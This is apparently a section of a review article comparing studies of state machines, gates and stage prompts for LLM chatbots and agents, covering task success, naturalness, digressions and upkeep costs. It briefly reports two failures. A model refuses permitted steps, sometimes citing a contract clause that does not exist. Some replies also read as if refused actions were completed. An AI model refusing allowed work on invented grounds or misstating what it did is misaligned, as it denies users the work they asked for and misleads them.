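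### Advice, blocking and a view of one step

Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested advice and blocking separately in *FlowAgent*. Their system follows workflows such as booking a hospital appointment. Before the model acts, one set of controllers lists the steps that are not yet available. After the model chooses an action, another set rejects it if a prerequisite is missing. The researchers removed these controls in simulated conversations where users changed their minds, skipped ahead or avoided the question. The table shows the percentage of conversations that reached the user's main goal, as judged by an LLM.

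| Controls | In-house workflows | STAR | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and blocking | 57.3 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| Advice only | 55.7 | 20.8 | 8.3 |
| Neither | 43.8 | 12.5 | 7.7 |

On the in-house workflows and the STAR dialogues, advice produced most of the gain and blocking added under two points. On SGD, blocking doubled the success rate, but the percentages match 4 of 24, 2 of 24 and 2 of 26 conversations, so the difference may be only two conversations. Telling the model about the state also produced most of the gain in the tool version of the purchase project.

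Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, tested a weaker coupling that never blocks anything. They turned written procedures into small programs, then put the whole program in the model's prompt in one condition and only the active part in another. On 125 banking tasks, showing only the active part raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 86.4% to 92.8% but lowered GPT-4o-mini from 75.2% to 48.8% and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 68.8% to 54.4%.

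In a further test on 819 tasks in seven fields, DeepSeek solved 88.2% with the whole program, 91.0% with the active part followed by the whole program, and 92.9% with the active part alone. Pointing out the current step therefore accounted for more of DeepSeek's gain than hiding the rest. The small Qwen model still did badly, with about the same results whether or not it could see the whole program.

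These results appear to conflict with the purchase project, where the smaller model gained the most from external state. But in Yu's system the model had to report when it entered and left each part of the program, whereas code updated the state in the purchase project. The weaker models in Yu's system almost always named the current step correctly when asked, but they did not reliably act on it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, kept running checks after it had completed the task. A weak model given a stage prompt therefore probably also needs code to decide when the stage is over.

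### Why a gate cannot force an action

A gate can only allow or refuse actions the model proposes, so it can do nothing when the model proposes none. Fred Schneider proved a version of this limit in computer security in 2000, as Zhang, Kweon and Han recount. He showed that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce exactly those rules that forbid something bad from happening. A monitor that can also insert its own actions can enforce more.

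The errors that remained under enforcement fit this theory. In 1,280 episodes, the large model failed to carry out an available step 68 times. In 35 cases the state machine had wrongly marked the step as blocked, and in 16 the model wrote the wrong code or number. In the other 17, the model declined even though the program had told it to go ahead. In nine of those, it cited a clause about a terminated project that did not exist.

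One of the paper's own tests contradicts its conclusion that enforcement "needs no obedience". Moving the instruction to the system prompt, with the gate unchanged, lowered the large model's score at 10 steps from 0.98 to 0.66 and the smaller model's score at 15 steps from 0.97 to 0.26. The gate still refused wrong actions, but the models no longer reliably performed the right ones.

This matters more when a stage produces only a reply. In the purchase project, the action is recorded separately from the model's words, so code can cancel it whatever the model has written. In counselling, the reply is itself the action. A gate can hold the stored stage at Explore, but it cannot make the model ask a question worth answering, and the conversation stalls if the model never asks one.

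Refusing an action after the reply has gone out can also mislead the listener. In one test with the smaller model, 70 of 86 refused actions came with a reply that read as if the work were done, because the model learned of the refusal only on the next turn. When the program reported the refusal at once and let the model rewrite its reply, this happened in none of 89 cases. A system that produces speech likewise has to hold back each draft until the check is complete.

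Code can guarantee the wording of a reply only by supplying the text. Ilagan and Ilagan's loop does this with its recovery reply, and Kadir's tutor did it with prepared texts, which made it less helpful. Shi and colleagues offer a partial alternative by giving some replies prerequisites. Their hospital agent may announce the result of a booking only after it has called the booking system, even if the user asks it to skip straight to the result. This works for statements that depend on a recorded event, but it would not help code determine whether a reply is a good exploratory question.

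The other option is to guide the model before it replies. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tests this on the telecoms tasks of τ²-bench, where an agent often has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and check the result. Many of these steps are only talk, so a check on the agent's own actions misses them. At each user turn, a second model call identifies the current position in a workflow graph and gives the agent the next unmet step. Code stores the position and blocks the first unauthorised attempt to change an account, but allows it if the agent tries again.

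With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the system solved 61% of the 114 telecoms tasks in all four attempts. The share was 20% with a gate that checked only account changes and 19% without any check. On retail tasks, whose policy has few steps that must come in a fixed order, the three results were within two percentage points of each other.

Kang and colleagues also tested the workflow and the tracking separately on 40 of the telecoms tasks. The agent solved 25% without help, 32.5% with the whole workflow in its own prompt, and 35% when the second model tracked progress from the policy text instead of the graph. The complete system solved 67.5%. FlowAgent's controllers, which the researchers ran on the same tasks, solved 35%. On retail tasks, putting the workflow in the agent's prompt lowered its score from 57.5% to 35%, while the complete system reached 72.5%.

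## Effects on naturalness and flexibility

In a randomised trial by Elahimanesh and colleagues, users found the chatbot with a state machine the most natural, even though a program that decides when a conversation may move on could easily make it feel stiff. The researchers assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three GPT-4o chatbots for eight days. The first used the twelve-state machine described earlier to teach the Self-Attachment Technique, a self-help therapy in which people learn to manage distress by imagining a caring bond with themselves as a child. The second used the same prompts merged into one. The third was an unguided GPT-4o with no knowledge of the therapy. Afterwards, participants rated their chatbot from 1 to 5.

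| Measure | State machine | Single prompt | Unguided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Memory of past conversations | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| Satisfaction | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| Off-topic replies (lower is better) | 1.73 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Ease of use | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.79 |

Only the difference in naturalness was statistically reliable (p = 0.0018), and it would remain so after a strict correction for testing seven measures. Based on the published averages and spreads, the state machine's true lead over the single prompt is probably between 0.4 and 1.4 points. With about 22 people per group, the trial could easily have missed differences of half a point, so it does not show that the three designs were equally trustworthy or satisfying.

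The survey also relied on single questions, which are less reliable than validated scales with several items. Different participants might take "natural" to mean tone, pace or length. Nearly all participants had a university degree, and the trial did not measure whether the therapy helped them.

### Shorter messages, memory and tailored exercises

Message length may explain part of the result. The state-machine chatbot sent each participant an average of 20.9 messages of about 230 characters. The single-prompt chatbot sent 14.6 messages of about 409 characters, and the unguided model sent 9.8 of about 635. These averages work out to about 4,800, 6,000 and 6,200 characters per person, so the state-machine chatbot wrote the least text but gave users the most chances to reply. A stage prompt gives the model one task at a time, while a prompt containing the whole procedure may lead it to ask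 about a feeling, explain an idea and suggest an exercise in a single message.

Message length cannot fully explain the naturalness scores, because the unguided model wrote the longest messages and still scored about the same as the single prompt. A designer can also ask for short replies in a single prompt, but the trial did not test this.

The state-machine version also had the long-term memory and tailored exercises mentioned earlier. Every three messages, a model summarised the user's feelings, preferences and circumstances for later use. Code narrowed 27 exercises to those that suited the day and the user's level, and a model then picked one and adapted it to the user's situation. A chatbot that remembers a quarrel with a sister and adapts an exercise to it may well seem more natural, whether or not a program stores the stage.

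Elahimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. They explain that the agents handling the different stages needed a shared memory to work together. But they could have removed one of the differences by giving the single-prompt chatbot the same summaries.

The ratings are also based on fairly little use. A user who feels low and does one exercise needs about eleven chatbot messages to get through the states, so 20.9 messages are roughly two complete sessions in eight days. Users might find the same sequence less natural after ten sessions.

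### Fixed wording and fixed order

A second user study suggests that fixed wording makes a chatbot stiffer than a fixed order of topics does. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (2024), 43 people each tried four chatbots that encouraged physical activity. One followed a script by psychology experts word for word. Another was GPT-4o given only a topic and its definition. The other two used GPT-4o with the script; one was offered only the replies that the script allowed next, and the other was trained on the script beforehand.

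| Chatbot | Linguistic quality (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Experts' questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 3.66 | 2.53 | 98.8% |
| Free GPT-4o | 3.76 | 2.99 | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o limited to the script's next replies | 3.95 | 3.07 | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o trained on the script | 3.60 | 2.94 | 70.2% |

The linguistic quality score combines five questions, including how natural and human-like the chatbot seemed. The chatbot limited to the script's next replies scored significantly higher than the fixed script and the trained model. It also scored higher than free GPT-4o, but that difference was smaller and not significant. There is therefore no sign that keeping to the experts' sequence made the chatbot less natural. One participant liked that this chatbot answered a specific question and then returned to the earlier topic. A participant complained that with the fixed script "there was no flexibility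 in what I could talk about".

The last column is less informative about free GPT-4o, which had never seen the experts' questions and so was unlikely to ask them.

The goal-setting experiment by Schimpf and colleagues had a similar result. Participants rated how strongly they sensed human contact on a scale from 1 to 7. A chatbot that took users through the steps with scripted messages scored 3.81, about the same as one that presented two fixed questions (3.76). When a model wrote the messages for the same steps and asked for missing details, the score was 4.25, and when it also made suggestions, the score was 4.34. The gap between 3.81 and 4.25 is barely larger than chance would produce, but the chatbot that asked for missing details at least did not seem more mechanical than the scripted one. None of the versions let users chat freely, so the experiment did not measure how much human contact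 people would sense without any steps.

A fixed order of questions can feel scripted even when no program enforces it. For *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) asked 100 employees of a technology company to discuss a stressful situation with GPT-4o. A single prompt instructed the model to work through 11 questions, acknowledge what the user had said and vary its wording. Many participants valued the structure because it helped them organise their thoughts. But one felt that the chatbot "wanted to ask certain questions as opposed to engage in conversation", and another called it "not human". A third disliked having to answer questions they felt they had already answered.

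That last complaint comes from the list of questions. The first asks about the situation, the third about the user's thoughts and the fifth about the user's feelings. Someone might begin with "My manager shouted at me, I feel humiliated and I keep thinking I'll lose my job", which answers all three. If the chatbot goes through the list anyway, it will seem not to have listened. An external record could help, because code can skip a question whose field is already full. The state machine in the sales calls never repeated an answered question with GPT-5.1, but it was slow and sounded robotic when its reader missed an answer.

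Control may also affect how users feel about what they have agreed to. People made better goals and plans with Schimpf and colleagues' more demanding chatbots, but were less intent on acting on them. Their intention averaged 5.87 with the two fixed questions and 5.22 with the chatbot that combined steps, follow-up questions and suggestions, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that users may have felt less ownership of the goal. They also point out that people who have to specify a date and a measurable result may realise how much work is involved, in which case the lower figure would be more realistic. The study did not follow participants to see who achieved their goals.

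### Repeated advice

Natural-sounding replies become mechanical when the system keeps repeating the same advice. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this "fatigue drift" in *State-Grounded Conditioning*. They encountered it in a chatbot that coaches video game players through a series of matches, where a recommendation could become tiresome by the fourth time even if it was sensible each time.

Their remedy is a scheduler that uses a record of the last 20 turns. After the chatbot gives a piece of advice, a cooldown keeps that advice out of the next few turns. LEKIA's cooldown started only after a refusal or hesitation, but this one follows every recommendation. Each type of advice has its own settings, for example:

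| Type of advice | Cooldown | Chance of staying available | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a line-up | 3 turns | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Suggest how to counter an opponent | 5 turns | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Explain a game rule | 2 turns | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Encourage the player | 4 turns | 0.30 | 0.4 |

At each turn, code removes any advice that is still in its cooldown, keeps each remaining item with the probability in the third column, and chooses among the kept items according to their weights. If no items are left, the chatbot answers without adding advice. With one item of each type available, this happens on about 5% of turns (0.40 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.70). If the line-up and the game rule are in their cooldowns, it happens on about 39% of turns. The chatbot therefore tends to give less advice after it has given a lot, as a human coach might.

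Liu and colleagues tested the system on 200 sessions, with human annotators who did not know which version had written a reply. Adding the scheduler to the rest of the system raised the share of sessions in which every reply suited the player's current situation from 56.5% to 83.5%. The score for how well the coaching progressed rose from 7.7 to 8.5 out of 10, and the score for consistency between turns from 8.9 to 9.2.

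This is good evidence that tracking earlier advice improves coaching. It is weaker evidence about monotony, because the paper does not report how often advice was repeated or what players thought of it. The cooldown also applies only to the advice the program selects, so the model could still bring up old advice in its own words.

The complete system began to respond after an average of 1.5 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for a single prompt, because it speaks a short introductory phrase while other parts of the program look up the player's data. This makes the pause less awkward, but the figures do not measure how long players waited for the substance of the answer.

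### Persistence and responsiveness

A stored state keeps a conversation steady, but it can make the system slow to respond to changes in the user. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) examined this trade-off with a stored mood instead of a stage. After each turn, a word-based sentiment tool estimated the mood of the exchange, and a program used the estimate to update the stored mood. The program then described the stored mood in the prompt for the next reply.

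The program updates the mood as if it had momentum. If a is the stored mood, r the latest reading and u the speed at which the mood is changing, then the new speed is μu + (1 − μ)(r − a), and the program adds this speed to a. The parameter μ sets the inertia. At μ = 0, the mood jumps to the latest reading. At μ = 0.95, the new speed is 95% of the previous speed plus 5% of the gap between the reading and the mood.

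Subaharan ran a 7-billion-parameter model through the same 25-turn script five times per condition. The user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. A run counted as recovered if the mood became positive after its lowest point. The last column shows how much the mood's path back up differed from its path down.

| Condition | Runs that recovered | Difference between paths |
|---|---|---|
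| No stored mood | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0 | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

With the strongest inertia, the mood was still negative at the end of the script, 11 turns after the user had made peace. The first row shows zero because, without a stored mood, the readings stayed close to neutral throughout and there was little to recover from. At μ = 0, the mood is just the latest reading, so the difference between the first two rows probably comes from describing the mood in the prompt rather than from long-term memory.

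All these figures describe the program's own mood variable. Nobody rated the conversations, so the study illustrates a trade-off but doesn't show how users would experience it.

A designer faces a similar trade-off when deciding how much evidence a change of stage requires. Suppose the state reader mistakenly reports readiness on 5% of turns. If the program requires two such reports in a row, and errors are independent, a false change can occur on only 0.25% of turns. But if the reader detects real readiness 90% of the time, it will do so twice in a row only 81% of the time, and even then the user waits an extra turn. The delay is probably worth it for a step that is hard to undo, such as showing a pupil the solution.

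### Digressions and ways back

People rarely keep to a procedure, and a fixed graph works badly with digressions like those Shi and colleagues simulated unless the designer has drawn a path for each. If users can make k kinds of digression from any of n stages, the graph needs nk paths out and nk paths back. It also needs a separate copy of each digression for every stage, because a finite state machine has no other memory of where to return. With 12 stages and three kinds of digression, this adds 36 states and 72 transitions.

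A program can avoid this by storing the interrupted stage in a variable and returning to it after the digression, so it needs only one handler for each kind of digression. In FlowAgent, Shi and colleagues' system, the hospital-booking workflow instead includes an action for answering questions outside the procedure. This action has no prerequisites, so it is always available, and a caller can ask about a symptom halfway through a booking without losing their place.

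Shi and colleagues compared FlowAgent with three agents that had the workflow only in their prompts. With GPT-4o and the in-house workflows, FlowAgent reached the user's main goal in 67.7% of ordinary conversations, compared with 57.3% to 62.5% for the others. When simulated users digressed, FlowAgent succeeded in 32.0% of conversations and the others in 16.2% to 18.2%, so external control and flexibility were compatible in this test. Shi and colleagues describe FlowAgent's decline as slight, but its success rate fell by more than half. Their separate test of the controls, described earlier, gives 57.3% for what seem to be the same conditions, so the ranking of the systems is more reliable than the rates.

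Returning to an earlier stage also requires a decision about what information to keep. If a caller changes hospital, the program has to check the department and the free appointments again, but the caller's identity number remains valid. FlowAgent's list of prerequisites shows which steps depend on the hospital. A counselling system needs a similar rule so that a client who remembers an important event during an exercise can go back and explore it without having to describe everything else again.

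### How tightly to hold each stage

The twelve-state chatbot in Elahimanesh and colleagues' trial shows how a designer can build flexibility into a strict structure. It first asks how the user feels, and users who feel well skip the exploration of distressing events. Users who want to talk more enter an open conversation state for at least four messages before the chatbot steers back towards an exercise. The chatbot asks before it suggests an exercise, and ends the conversation in a friendly way if the user declines. After an exercise, the user can finish or try another.

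More states allow shorter and more specific prompts, but they create more points at which the program can misjudge the user. A designer should therefore add a state only when the chatbot has to behave differently in it. For example, "ask about the event" and "ask how the event felt" can usually share one state.

A minimum number of turns keeps the chatbot from rushing a person who has just begun to talk, but it also delays people who have little to add. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, one participant said that their problem "was basic and didn't need to have that many turns", while another wanted a longer conversation at the start so that the chatbot could get to know them. No single minimum would have suited both. A rule based on missing information, like the one Schimpf and colleagues used for goals, adapts better to the user but works only where the designer can list what a complete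 answer contains.

Open conversation is the most flexible option and the hardest to control, since the program tracks only that the user is talking. Its main risk is stalling. Elahimanesh and colleagues set a minimum length for the open state but describe no maximum. A maximum would prevent endless talk but could cut someone off mid-story, so it seems better for the chatbot to ask, when the limit is reached, whether the user wants to continue or move on. As in LEKIA, it should not keep asking after a refusal.

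Every design also needs a route for messages that fit no state. In the game coach, a table links about 50 kinds of request to the software tools needed to answer them. When a request matches none of these, the language model writes a plan and the program follows it. This keeps the conversation going, but the plan lacks the table's guarantees, so Liu and colleagues count how often the program relies on one. A high count means that users want something the table does not cover.

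### The cost of writing and maintaining stages

Fully scripting a conversation's stages takes a lot of work. For *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, fifteen people with degrees in psychology wrote more than 1,800 utterances on 26 topics and arranged them in branching dialogues. To reduce this work, the researchers designed a second system in which experts write only the topics, the key questions and optional advice. At each turn, a model chooses whether to ask a question, give advice or reflect on what the user has said. It rewords the experts' questions and advice to fit the conversation and writes the reflections itself. The experts don't have to script every branch, but the model controls the order of the conversation.

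When a model writes the wording for a stage, designers have less text to write but still need to do a lot of testing. Schimpf and colleagues went through more than ten rounds of development with students and small groups of online participants before their experiment.

For the game coach, the first of three components took about one engineer-month to build, plus the table of requests. The component that compares a player's request with the player's current data before the model replies relied on an existing product database. Liu and colleagues estimate that without one, the component's initial cost would roughly double. Maintenance takes about one engineer-week a month, of which around 40% goes into updating the data fields, 30% into extending the table, 20% into adjusting the cooldowns and 10% into monitoring.

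Liu and colleagues consider this less work to plan for than repairing prompts whenever the underlying model changes, but they did not measure how much work those repairs would take. Writing prompts also takes effort, and a team with expertise in psychology, AI and interface design worked through several versions of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' single prompt. The coach's comparison systems were tuned less than the finished product, so some of the coach's advantage may come from the extra tuning rather than the stored state.
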